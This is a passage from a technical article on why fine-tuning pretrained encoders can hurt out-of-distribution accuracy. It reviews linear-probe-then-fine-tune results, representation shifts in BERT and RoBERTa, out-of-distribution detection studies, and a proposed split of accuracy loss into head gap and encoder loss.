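The two squared lengths are nearly equal, so $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2$ must be nearly equal to $(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2$. This means the starting head was already about as well aligned as the correct one. If it was not, some part of the model is wrong.

The proof drops constant factors that the printed bound does not restore, so the bound's exact values are unreliable. With the typical sizes above, a training span in a random position, $w_\star$ of length 1 and a head that starts at zero, the cosine is about 0.6 and the bracket is $0.6/(10 \times 4) - \epsilon$, or $0.015 - \epsilon$. For comparison, a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1 on this scale if the new domain varies equally in all directions with unit variance. The theorem therefore guarantees only a very small amount of damage,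 and none once the pretrained features are off by more than 0.015, though the actual damage may be far larger.

Squaring also removes the sign of the head. In the example, the starting heads 1 and −1 have the same $\varphi$ and therefore the same bound of about 0.17, but their errors on $(0, 1)$ are 0.2 and 1.8. A starting head of −1.41 has no alignment error by this definition, but it ends with an output of −1 where 1 is correct.

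### Stopping early, and starting from a probed head

Stopping training when accuracy begins to fall is a standard remedy for overfitting, but it does not help in this model because the bound holds throughout training. In the example that starts from $v = 0$, the output on $(0, 1)$ is always 0.71 times the current $v$, which rises steadily to 0.88. Stopping earlier therefore gives an output below 0.62 and a worse fit to the training input. In the run that starts from $v = -1$, the output rises from −0.71 to −0.5 and then falls to −0.80, so it is never positive.

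Changing the starting head does help. Kumar and colleagues proposed LP-FT, which fits a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network from the probed head. Practitioners had already used this as a heuristic, though not for OOD accuracy. In the model with perfect pretrained features, LP-FT has no OOD error at any point during fine-tuning, but neither does linear probing alone. The probe already fits the training data exactly, so the gradients for the head and encoder are both zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

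Kumar and colleagues recommend LP-FT for cases where the pretrained features are imperfect and the probe cannot fit the training data. Fine-tuning can then improve on the probe, and they prove that it does so in-distribution under mild conditions. They also prove that as $B_0$ approaches $B_\star$, the probe's OOD error becomes negligible relative to that of fine-tuning from a random head. They have no upper bound on the OOD error of LP-FT with imperfect features, so their argument for using it in this case is an intuition supported by experiments.

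### Ten shifts between image datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested image classifiers on ten OOD test sets. For six of them, the encoder was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The other four derive from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and for these the encoder was a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, OpenAI's method for matching images with their captions. They chose each method's learning rate or regularisation using in-distribution data and kept the OOD data for testing.

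Joint fine-tuning averaged 85.1 percent accuracy in-distribution, compared with 82.9 percent for linear probing. On the out-of-distribution sets, linear probing did better, averaging 66.2 percent compared with 59.3 percent for fine-tuning. LP-FT, which trains the head by linear probing before fine-tuning the whole model, had the best average on both, at 85.7 percent in-distribution and 68.9 percent out-of-distribution.

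| Training data → OOD test set | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe minus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 (near replica) | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 (near replica) | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of each class) | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of each animal) | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| FMoW (satellite images, other continents) | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
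| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| DomainNet (sketches → photographs, clip art, paintings) | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |

Fine-tuning did better than probing on the two test sets that closely replicate the training data, as the theory would lead us to expect, since a near replica has little outside the training span. Probing did better on the other eight, by ten points on average, which is also the direction the theory predicts.

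The size of the gap is much less uniform. Without DomainNet, the OOD averages are 59.7 percent for fine-tuning and 64.7 percent for probing. If ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are also excluded, they are 65.3 and 66.6 percent. DomainNet is also a poor example of a trade-off between domains, because fine-tuning did worse than probing even in-distribution, at 84.5 percent against 89.4. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the small training set, around 20,000 sketches, may be the reason.

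All three of the large gaps come from encoders pretrained with CLIP. CLIP encoders also had larger gaps within a single dataset, Living-17, where probing beat fine-tuning by 4.4 points with a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, 11.3 points with a ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP, and 6.1 points with CLIP's vision transformer. This may be because CLIP's pretraining data include both photographs and sketches, so its encoder already represents the new domains well and fine-tuning can do more damage. The ImageNet results also rest on a single run per setting. In those experiments, fine-tuning used randomly cropped and flipped images and probing did not, but fine-tuning did worse without the cropping and flipping, so this difference does not explain the gap.

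The theory requires good pretrained features, and one experiment varied their quality by using an earlier, weaker pretraining method, whose features gave 10 percent lower accuracy on ImageNet. With these features, fine-tuning beat probing on Living-17 both in-distribution (96 percent against 92) and on the new subtypes (71 against 66). The reversal fits the theory, but nobody can measure $\epsilon$ for a real encoder, because nobody knows $B_\star$. Any case in which fine-tuning wins can therefore be attributed to poor features after the fact.

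*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness (61 percent) and full fine-tuning the highest (73 percent). The strategies other than linear probing hardly differed. Kumar and colleagues had warned that an encoder pretrained only on ImageNet does poorly on the drawings and paintings in DomainNet, and similarly weak features could explain this result. If so, the benefit of probing would depend on the quality of the encoder's features, which a developer cannot check in advance.

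The effect of fine-tuning varies just as much among encoders for brain recordings. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), fine-tuning was less accurate than training a probe on the frozen encoder in 28 of 109 conditions. Fine-tuning lowered one encoder's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average, and raised another's in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, but it compared only probing and full fine-tuning, so it did not test whether reducing distortion would prevent them.

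### How far the representations moved

Accuracy alone cannot show that distortion is the cause, so Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's representation. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The OOD images moved less, as predicted, and the difference is well outside the margin of error. But they still moved 89 percent as far as the in-distribution images, whereas in the linear model an input at right angles to the training data would not move at all.

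OOD images also moved less than in-distribution images on two other datasets, 85 percent as far on Entity-30 and 77 percent as far on DomainNet. On FMoW, however, the OOD images, which came from Africa and Europe, moved 15 percent farther than images from North America, where the training images came from.

A ratio near 1 is compatible with the theory, because images from a new domain always lie partly within the span of the training data. In the linear model, an input with 89 percent of its length inside that span could produce the ratio on Living-17, even though about 46 percent of its length would lie outside (the squared lengths add up, not the lengths themselves). But the same ratio would arise if the encoder moved all images in much the same way and the head suited both domains equally well. The ratio compares distances without regard to direction, while the theory is about whether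 the same head still fits both sets of representations. An encoder could preserve or break that fit whether it shifted the representations by equal or very different amounts.

The result was clearer for LP-FT, which moved the representations by 0.0011 and 0.0009 on Living-17, nearly twenty times less than ordinary fine-tuning, and about a thousand times less on DomainNet. The direction of the difference again matched the theory. However, part of the reduction may come from lower learning rates, which would also move the encoder less. The best learning rate for LP-FT tended to be lower than for fine-tuning, and on ImageNet Kumar and colleagues searched a range ten times lower for LP-FT.

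"Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" gives its best evidence that LP-FT does more than raise accuracy everywhere in an experiment on CIFAR-10. The experiment compared an LP-FT model with an ordinary fine-tuned model at points in training where both had 97.2 percent accuracy in-distribution. On STL, the new domain, the LP-FT model had 90.2 percent accuracy and the ordinary fine-tuned model had 81.8 percent.

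LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) does not reliably beat linear probing alone on new domains. On Living-17, it scored 77.0 percent with one CLIP encoder and 86.1 percent with the other, compared with 78.6 and 87.6 percent for linear probing. Its main advantage is that it adds the in-distribution accuracy of fine-tuning with little or no loss of accuracy on new domains.

The prediction about early stopping held on average but not on every dataset. When Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy, fine-tuning's average OOD accuracy rose from 59.3 to 61.3 percent, still below the 67.1 percent that probing reached when tuned the same way. On STL, the gap between the two methods shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6. On FMoW, fine-tuning rose from 32.0 to 40.2 percent, above the probe's 37.1 percent. At least one real network therefore passed through good settings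 that ordinary selection missed, which the linear model rules out when the pretrained features are good.

### From the linear model to real networks

The proof relies on the encoder not changing along unseen directions and on $vv^\top - BB^\top$ staying constant. Neither holds exactly in a transformer. A transformer applies the same weight matrices to every word of every input, so an update computed on training sentences also changes its output for sentences unlike any of them. BERT's input vectors, however, do behave like the linear model. Each word piece in the vocabulary has its own vector, and a word piece that never occurs in the training dataset gets no gradient. Its vector keeps its pretrained value, apart from weight decay, while all the layers above it change.

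The linear argument could also be applied to the whole network, because near its starting weights a network behaves approximately like a linear model with one input dimension per weight. BERT would have 110 million dimensions, and MNLI's training pairs, with three class scores each, can span at most about 1.2 million of them, so nearly all directions would be unseen. Kumar and colleagues mention an extension of this kind as future work, and also leave open the effects of nonlinear units, different learning rates across layers and explicit regularisation. *FACT* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing fine-tuning examples, still relies on the original gradient argument and acknowledges that it is a simplification.

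The conserved quantity has proved more useful in later theory than the unseen directions. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying layerwise linear models first, gives its general form for two layers. It also notes that the weights of one layer control how fast the other changes, even in nonlinear networks. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) uses the same invariant in networks where each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, $u$ and $v$. There $u^2 - v^2$ stays constant for each coordinate, as $v^2 - b_1^2$ did in the example, and it influences which solution fine-tuning reaches.

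In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) model a two-layer network in which the sizes of each layer's initial weights, both before pretraining and when the new head is added, determine whether fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features, revises them or does both. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer allow both, while very large initial weights in the head make the solution depend less on what pretraining learned. They place the theory of Kumar and colleagues among analyses of dense linear networks with one output, which cannot distinguish training that keeps features nearly fixed from training that learns new ones. The same initialization settings also affected fine-tuning in convolutional image networks and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The researchers measured error only on the fine-tuning task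 itself, so their results bear on how much the encoder changes but do not show what happens in a new domain.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) gives a result for nonlinear networks that bears directly on LP-FT. In its setting, the correct output is a sum of $m + 1$ ReLU units. Pretraining has already found $m$ of them, and fine-tuning has to find the last. Fine-tuning starts from a network with those $m$ units plus one unit whose weights are very small and point in a random direction.

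In this setting, the frozen encoder is missing one unit, so the best head found by linear probing compensates by putting the wrong weights on the other $m$ units. Once the network begins to learn the missing unit, those weights have to change again, and the encoder changes with them. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) delays distortion but doesn't prevent it.

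They tested this with 20 known units, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 random training inputs. After fine-tuning, they fitted a new head to the pretraining task and measured the remaining error, so that a mismatch with the old head would not count as damage to the encoder. LP-FT and ordinary fine-tuning caused comparable damage. LP-FT did well on test data in the first epochs and then got worse. The training inputs spanned all 500 dimensions, so the encoder evidently lost pretrained features even though training covered every input direction.

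This seems to conflict with the tiny changes in representations that Kumar and colleagues measured under LP-FT. Those changes were probably small because their encoders already had most of the features the tasks required. A probe on the frozen Living-17 encoder already reached 96.5 percent accuracy in-distribution, so the second stage had little to learn. If the task requires a feature that the encoder doesn't have, starting from a probed head may protect the representations less.

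Boursier and Flammarion propose training the head much faster than the encoder, so that the head always fits the current representations. They prove that, in the limit of an infinitely fast head and a vanishingly small new unit, the units found in pretraining stay fixed while the new one converges to the correct direction. The number of examples required is proportional to the input dimension, regardless of how many units pretraining found. The proof assumes that the correct units are at right angles to one another and that the input dimension is at least of order $m^2$. In their experiment, the method caused almost no distortion but needed many more epochs.

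Kumar and colleagues included a milder version of this remedy among their baselines on Living-17. They gave the head a learning rate ten times that of the encoder, and accuracy on the new subtypes rose from 77.7 to 80.4 percent. Penalizing the encoder's distance from its pretrained weights gave 80.0 percent. LP-FT reached 82.6 percent, which suggests that when an encoder already has most of the features it needs, starting with a good head helps more than training the head faster.

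## Where inputs from a new domain land after fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Living-17 moved the representations of new-domain images almost as far as those of images from the training domain. Where the representations ended up matters more for the decision boundary than how far they moved.

Fine-tuning might move the training inputs away but leave new-domain inputs close to their pretrained positions, where the boundary would divide them more or less arbitrarily. Or it might pull the new inputs into the training classes' clusters, as when the doctor and lawyer pair lands among MNLI's entailment pairs. Moving the boundary would then help less, because splitting a tight cluster would misclassify some of the training examples in it.

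Before fine-tuning, the classes are barely separated. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured this in RoBERTa-base, which has BERT's design but more varied pretraining data. On the IMDB film reviews, the average representations of positive and negative reviews were 0.6 degrees apart, and a single review was typically 6 degrees from its class average. After one pass of fine-tuning, the averages were 87 degrees apart, and a review was typically 22 degrees from its class average. At least one class had therefore left the narrow range of directions in which both started. If reviews from a new domain stayed in that range, the training loss would do little to place the boundary sensibly among them.

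### Smaller changes outside the training domain

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found some evidence that the representations of unfamiliar text stay where they were after fine-tuning. They compared BERT before and after fine-tuning with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It involves running the same $n$ inputs through both encoders and computing the cosine similarity of every pair of output vectors from each encoder. The score is the correlation between the two resulting lists of $n(n-1)/2$ similarities. It is 1 if fine-tuning left the pattern of similarities intact and falls towards 0 as the pattern is lost.

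Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and, separately, on SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared each fine-tuned model with its pretrained version on inputs from its own dataset and, as a control, on random Wikipedia sentences. They used 5,000 word pieces at a time and averaged the results over three BERT models that they had pretrained from scratch. For both kinds of input, the representations changed mostly in the last few layers, but they changed much more for the dataset's own inputs. On Wikipedia sentences, the second-to-last layer of the MNLI model still had a similarity score of 0.84 with its pretrained version.

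The gap remained when the inputs were MNLI premises or SQuAD questions alone, so the two-part format of the inputs doesn't explain it. The scores also hardly differed between training examples and held-out examples from the same dataset, so the change doesn't depend on whether the encoder was trained on a particular sentence.

These results match what feature distortion predicts, but they fall well short of showing that the boundary misses new inputs. The analysis used the vectors of individual word pieces, whereas the head uses only the summary vector. A high score also shows only that the inputs kept their arrangement relative to one another, not that they stayed in place. If fine-tuning rotated all the vectors together, their cosine similarities would stay the same, but a head that suits the rotated vectors could fail on the originals. The control is also an easy case, because BERT's pretraining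 text included Wikipedia and a lone Wikipedia sentence has no second sentence to entail or contradict. A premise and hypothesis from a new genre contain far more of what fine-tuning on MNLI trains an encoder to detect.

Merchant and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the frozen word vectors to label grammar and meaning. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the score for naming grammatical constituents fell by 2.2 points from 84.4, and the score for dependencies, such as which word is the subject of a verb, fell by 0.5 points from 95.5. Most of the information needed for the doctor and lawyer pair therefore remains in the word vectors, but these scores don't show whether it reaches the summary vector.

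### Wider gaps between the classes

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, studied class clusters in five sizes of BERT, from 4 to 110 million parameters. Their tool groups representations into clusters that each contain a single label and whose convex hulls do not overlap. (A convex hull is the smallest region without dents that holds all the points.) Any boundary that fits the data has to pass between clusters with different labels. Zhou and Srikumar measured the gap between two clusters as twice the margin of the max-margin hyperplane between them. In the largest model, fine-tuning increased every label's distance to the nearest other label.

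One conjecture is that a wider gap between classes leaves room for more classifiers that separate the training data, and that this improves generalization. For a new domain, the extra room can be a problem. Suppose two classes sit at −1 and 1 on a line before fine-tuning and at −5 and 5 afterwards. Before fine-tuning, every threshold that fits the data puts an input at 2 in the upper class. Afterwards, any threshold between −5 and 5 fits, so if the input stays at 2, some of these thresholds put it in the upper class and others in the lower.

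Fine-tuning tends to produce large margins, so it would put the threshold near 0 and classify that input correctly. This works only because the pretrained classes happened to lie on either side of 0. If they had started at 1 and 3, the same threshold would assign every input that fine-tuning hadn't moved to the upper class.

Fine-tuning also made the layout of training examples diverge from that of test examples from the same dataset. Zhou and Srikumar listed the distances between all pairs of labels, once for the training set and once for the test set, and correlated the two lists. They also trained a new two-layer classifier on the frozen representations and measured its accuracy. For a BERT with 29 million parameters, the results before and after fine-tuning were:

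| Task | Training–test similarity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.96 → 0.72 | 94.25 → 94.43 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 0.93 → 0.78 | 92.93 → 94.48 |
| Semantic role of prepositions | 0.84 → 0.54 | 74.22 → 74.57 |
| Semantic function of prepositions | 0.82 → 0.44 | 86.26 → 85.08 |

Similarity fell in all four tasks, but accuracy fell in only one, by 1.2 points, so a change in how representations are arranged does not reliably predict a loss of accuracy. Some of the distance between new-domain inputs and training inputs must also come from fitting the training set, since it appears even when the domain stays the same. A fair comparison therefore needs unseen examples from the training domain as a baseline.

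### Foreign text becomes harder to recognise

The evidence that fine-tuning pulls new inputs into the training clusters comes mostly from work on detection, which tries to flag inputs from elsewhere. A common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$M(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean representation of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training representations. A given step away from a class mean counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little. The detector flags inputs whose distance exceeds a threshold, usually one that lets 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. Its miss rate is the share of foreign inputs that also pass.

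Uppaal and colleagues treated IMDB as familiar and SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts with the same positive and negative labels, as foreign. With the pretrained encoder, one detector missed 0.4 percent of the SST-2 texts. After ten passes of fine-tuning on IMDB, it missed 61.8 percent. Adding a loss that draws examples of the same class together raised this to 80.0 percent. The miss rate of a second detector, based on the distance to nearby training examples, rose from 21.0 to 74.1 percent under ordinary fine-tuning.

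Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, ran a broader comparison with the same RoBERTa model. They had four pairs of datasets with the same classes in different domains: IMDB and SST-2 in both directions, and two datasets of toxic comments, one of them from Twitter, in both directions. Another four tests used new classes from the familiar domain. The average miss rates, over five random seeds, were:

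| Encoder behind the Mahalanobis detector | New domain, same classes (%) | Same domain, new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuned, with an optimizer that preserves pretrained features | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Fine-tuned, head learning rate ten times higher | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| LP-FT | 60.3 | 41.6 |

Fine-tuning makes it harder to detect inputs from a new domain but easier to detect inputs from new classes. Chen and colleagues attribute the first effect to a loss of task-agnostic features, which are general properties of a text that don't help predict its label. Length is one such feature, and it alone nearly separates IMDB reviews, which average 230 word pieces, from SST-2 texts, which average 19. During fine-tuning on SST-2, Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested how well a classifier could use the sentence representation to predict the sentence's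 length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became harder to predict as the detector got worse at recognising IMDB reviews as coming from a new domain.

That is a correlation within one training run, although they report similar trends on other datasets. LP-FT usually changes the encoder less, so its lower miss rate supports their explanation. But that rate was still twice the pretrained encoder's.

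This is compatible with the results of Merchant and colleagues, who found little change in Wikipedia sentences and little loss of grammatical information. They compared Wikipedia sentences only with one another, so the whole group could have moved towards the training data without lowering the score. They also studied word vectors, and fine-tuning can remove information about a text's length from the vector that the classifier head takes as input while leaving grammatical information in the word vectors. The content of the text from the new domain probably matters as well. A sentiment encoder has learned to respond to praise and blame, which a film review from another website expresses but an encyclopedia sentence usually doesn't.

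Published plots differ on where inputs from a new domain land. Uppaal and colleagues describe them as landing between the class clusters. Their example is a newsgroup topic classifier given film reviews and entailment pairs, for which it has no correct label. Chen and colleagues plotted the case at issue here, a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 and given IMDB reviews. The IMDB reviews became almost indistinguishable from the SST-2 ones. This plot is only rough evidence because it was made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and tends to preserve neighbours better than distances.

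The detectors' ranking scores suggest that the merging is incomplete. A score is the probability that the detector rates a random familiar text as more familiar than a random foreign one, so 50 percent is chance level. After fine-tuning, the score was still 89 percent for Uppaal and colleagues' IMDB model and averaged 72 percent across Chen and colleagues' four same-class pairs. Many foreign texts lie among the familiar ones, but as a group they remain somewhat farther from the class means.

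### Detection and classification can come apart

Detecting that an input comes from a new domain is a different task from classifying it correctly. A head that responds only to sentiment can label a book review correctly even if the encoder's representation makes it easy to recognize as a book review. The reverse happens in Zhao and colleagues' example, where both domains fill the same interval. If the points are spread evenly, no detector can separate the domains, yet any head that is right in one is wrong in the other. Chen and colleagues note that accuracy tends to drop on new domains, but their miss rates don't show which of the texts the detector missed were also misclassified.

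In some cases, failing to detect a new domain is exactly what a classifier needs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, study image classifiers whose training data come from a single domain, such as satellite images. They illustrate their theory with a linear encoder $A$ and two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An input is $x = ya + s$, where $a$ is the class direction and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. Training minimises

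$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|w\|^2 + \|A\|^2\right).$$

If $A$ responds to directions orthogonal to $a$, the penalty rises and the prediction of $y$ doesn't improve, so the best encoder responds only to $a$. If a new domain shifts every input by some $\delta$ orthogonal to $a$, then $A(x+\delta) = Ax$, and the input's representation doesn't change. Yang and colleagues call the general phenomenon domain-sensitivity collapse and treat it as a failure, because no detector that uses the representation can detect the shift. The class scores don't change either, so the classifier is as accurate in the new domain as in the old one.

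In Kumar and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, unseen directions keep their pretrained effect on the representation because the model leaves out the penalty. How much the penalty matters depends on the training run. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 300 epochs, or about 127,000 steps on their largest dataset, which has 108,060 microscope images of kidney tissue. With their learning rate of 0.1 and decay coefficient of 0.0005, a weight that got no gradient would shrink to well under 1 percent of its starting size if the learning rate stayed constant. In a typical BERT run on MNLI, it would shrink by less than 2 percent, by the estimate given earlier. Short fine-tuning of a language model is therefore closer to Kumar and colleagues' case, at least in terms of weight decay.

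For nonlinear networks, Yang and colleagues prove bounds on how well detectors based on distance or on the head's confidence can tell familiar images from foreign ones. These detectors can barely separate the two if both kinds of image have little of their representation outside the few directions that separate the classes, and if they look alike within those directions. Yang and colleagues present the bounds as a diagnosis of why detectors fail and do not claim that the bounds are tight.

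Their eight benchmarks consist of colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. To measure collapse they used the effective rank,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and absent elsewhere, $r$ is 10. A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 dimensions, but on six of the eight benchmarks the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. With six classes of colon tissue, for example, it was 5.2.

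Rocks and waste were exceptions, with effective ranks of 308 for the five rock classes and 79 for the six waste classes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of images within each class. The small size of both training sets doesn't explain the difference alone, because the yoga pose training set was also small and its effective rank was only 4.5.

The suppression was incomplete even on the six collapsed benchmarks. In 28 of 30 training splits, foreign images had more of their representation outside the main class directions than familiar images did. This is evidence against the stronger claim in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that single-domain training inevitably discards all domain information, although that paper also analyses partial collapse.

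The size of the effect on detection depends on the network. Yang and colleagues report the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95 percent of foreign ones, so their figures cannot be compared with the miss rates for text. With ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged an average of 25.6 percent of familiar images. With DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on varied images, the average was 1.1 percent when the encoder was frozen and 22.3 percent after fine-tuning.

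To restore the lost information, the paper trains the classifier to predict both the labels and the non-class information in a frozen DINOv2 encoder's representations. This cuts the ResNet-50 figure to 13.9 percent. The paper's large headline improvements are averages for ResNet-50. Fine-tuned DINOv2, which is closer to the transformers discussed here, improves only from 22.3 to 21.5 percent.

These results provide little evidence about boundary errors in a new domain, because most of the foreign images belong to none of the classifier's classes. The test sets include handwritten digits, textures and chest X-rays, and a rock classifier has no correct label for an X-ray.

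### Distance from the boundary

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured how far representations lie from the boundary itself. If the head predicts class $j$, the distance to the hyperplane where class $k$ would tie with it is

$$d_k = \frac{|(w_j-w_k)\cdot h + b_j-b_k|}{\|w_j-w_k\|}.$$

With several classes, the distance to the region where the classifier predicts $k$ can be larger than the formula gives, because another class may score higher than $k$ at the point where $k$ ties with the current class. The formula is exact for the nearest competing class. If two rows of a BERT head differ by as much as they do at initialization, a score gap of 2.2 puts the representation 2.8 units from the boundary, about a tenth of the representation's maximum possible length.

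In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Liu and Qin found that familiar images tended to lie farther from the decision boundaries than unfamiliar ones, meaning images of classes not seen in training. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a familiar image had a greater average distance to the boundaries than an unfamiliar one 83 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the unfamiliar dataset. Dividing that average by the representation's distance from the training mean raised the range to 84 to 94 percent. Distance from the mean alone was nearly useless for telling the two apart, at 42 to 59 percent.

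The foreign images were at ordinary distances from the centre of the training data but closer to the decision boundaries. Hein and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, concerns regions far from the data. Liu and Qin removed overlapping classes from their ImageNet tests, though, so we should expect the classifier to be less decisive about the remaining images.

Chen and colleagues' experiments allow a similar measurement for text from a new domain with the same classes. One of their detectors scores each text by its highest class probability. With two classes, as in sentiment analysis and the usual setup of toxicity detection, ranking texts by this probability is the same as ranking them by their distance from the decision boundary in the last linear layer's input space.

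On the four same-class pairs, this detector ranked a familiar text above a new-domain one 65 percent of the time and missed 89 percent of new-domain texts. So new-domain texts lay somewhat closer to the boundary than familiar ones, but only about 11 percent were as close as the closest 5 percent of familiar texts. The small shifts that the head's leftover starting weights can produce are therefore unlikely to cause errors on most new-domain texts.

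### Typos in larger language models

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, studied a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a learned set of 65,536. They put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5 percent of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. As typos became more frequent, accuracy fell further and the vectors took more directions to describe. At the same 5 percent rate, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent, even though its reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the typo.

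A typo usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, so adding typos resembles moving to a new domain with the same classes. The result also supports the claim that unfamiliar inputs get unusual representations in a larger model, although the extra directions may partly reflect text that is unfamiliar to the autoencoder. However, Suresh and colleagues did not train a classification head on one dataset, and a typo may destroy information about the question long before the model produces an answer. Llama's vectors still change when typos are added, which fits the RoBERTa results, where a change of domain was easy to see until fine-tuning narrowed the encoder to a few classes.

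## Replacing the head to see how much accuracy returns

Researchers can measure how many errors a better boundary would prevent in a new domain by replacing the source head with one fitted to that domain and testing it on further examples from the domain. Distances between representations can only suggest that the original boundary fits badly.

### Head gap and encoder loss

Write $A(g, v)$ for the new-domain accuracy of an encoder $g$ with a head $v$. Let $g_0$ be the pretrained encoder, $g_1$ the fine-tuned encoder, $v_{\text{src}}$ the source head, and $v_{\text{new}}(g)$ the target-fitted head for encoder $g$. The head gap is

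$$G = A(g_1, v_{\text{new}}(g_1)) - A(g_1, v_{\text{src}}).$$

The head gap cannot reveal damage to the encoder, because both of its terms use the fine-tuned one. A second difference can. Call it the encoder loss:

$$E = A(g_0, v_{\text{new}}(g_0)) - A(g_1, v_{\text{new}}(g_1)).$$

If $E$ is positive, fine-tuning made the class harder to recover linearly in the new domain. If it is negative, fine-tuning made it easier.

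Suppose three fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained encoder and train on film reviews, and all three resulting classifiers classify 72 percent of book reviews correctly.

| Invented run | Source head | New head, fine-tuned encoder | New head, pretrained encoder | Head gap | Encoder loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 88 | 84 | 16 | −4 |
| B | 72 | 74 | 84 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 72 | 80 | 84 | 8 | 4 |

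In run A, fine-tuning improved the encoder for book reviews, but the head doesn't use the improvement. In run B, a new head hardly helps because fine-tuning removed most of the information it would need. Run C has both problems. The two differences add up to 12 points in every run, so knowing only that a probe on the pretrained encoder beats the fine-tuned classifier by 12 points isn't enough to tell whether the problem is in the encoder, the head or both.

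### What a new head can and cannot separate

A large head gap is consistent with every account except missing information, so testing the inconsistent-encoder account requires fitting one head to both domains. Suppose that in run A such a head classifies 93 percent of film reviews and 87 percent of book reviews correctly. Then one boundary could have worked for both domains, and the inconsistent-encoder account fails. If the best such head reached only 82 and 76 percent, that account would be much more plausible.

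The sum of the two error rates is 0.20 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. The smallest sum that any head can reach is the joint error $\lambda$ in the theory of domain adaptation that Ben-David and co-authors published in 2010. For two classes, their theory bounds the new-domain error of any head $v$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(v) \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}(v) + D + \lambda,$$

where $D$ is the largest difference between the domains in how often two heads disagree. To see why, compare $v$ with the head $v^*$ that has the smallest joint error. In the new domain, $v$ can be wrong only where $v^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most $D$ more often than in the training domain, and in the training domain they disagree only where one of them is wrong.

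Under the free-head account, $\lambda$ is small and $D$ is large, because heads that agree on the training data disagree on other data. Under the inconsistent-encoder account, $\lambda$ is large. It equals 1 in Zhao and colleagues' example. This is the highest possible value for two classes, because reversing all of a head's answers changes its error rate from $e$ to $1 - e$.

Under the shortcut account, $\lambda$ is also small and $D$ is large, so fitting a head to both domains cannot distinguish it from the free-head account. Telling the two apart requires training repeatedly on the original dataset.

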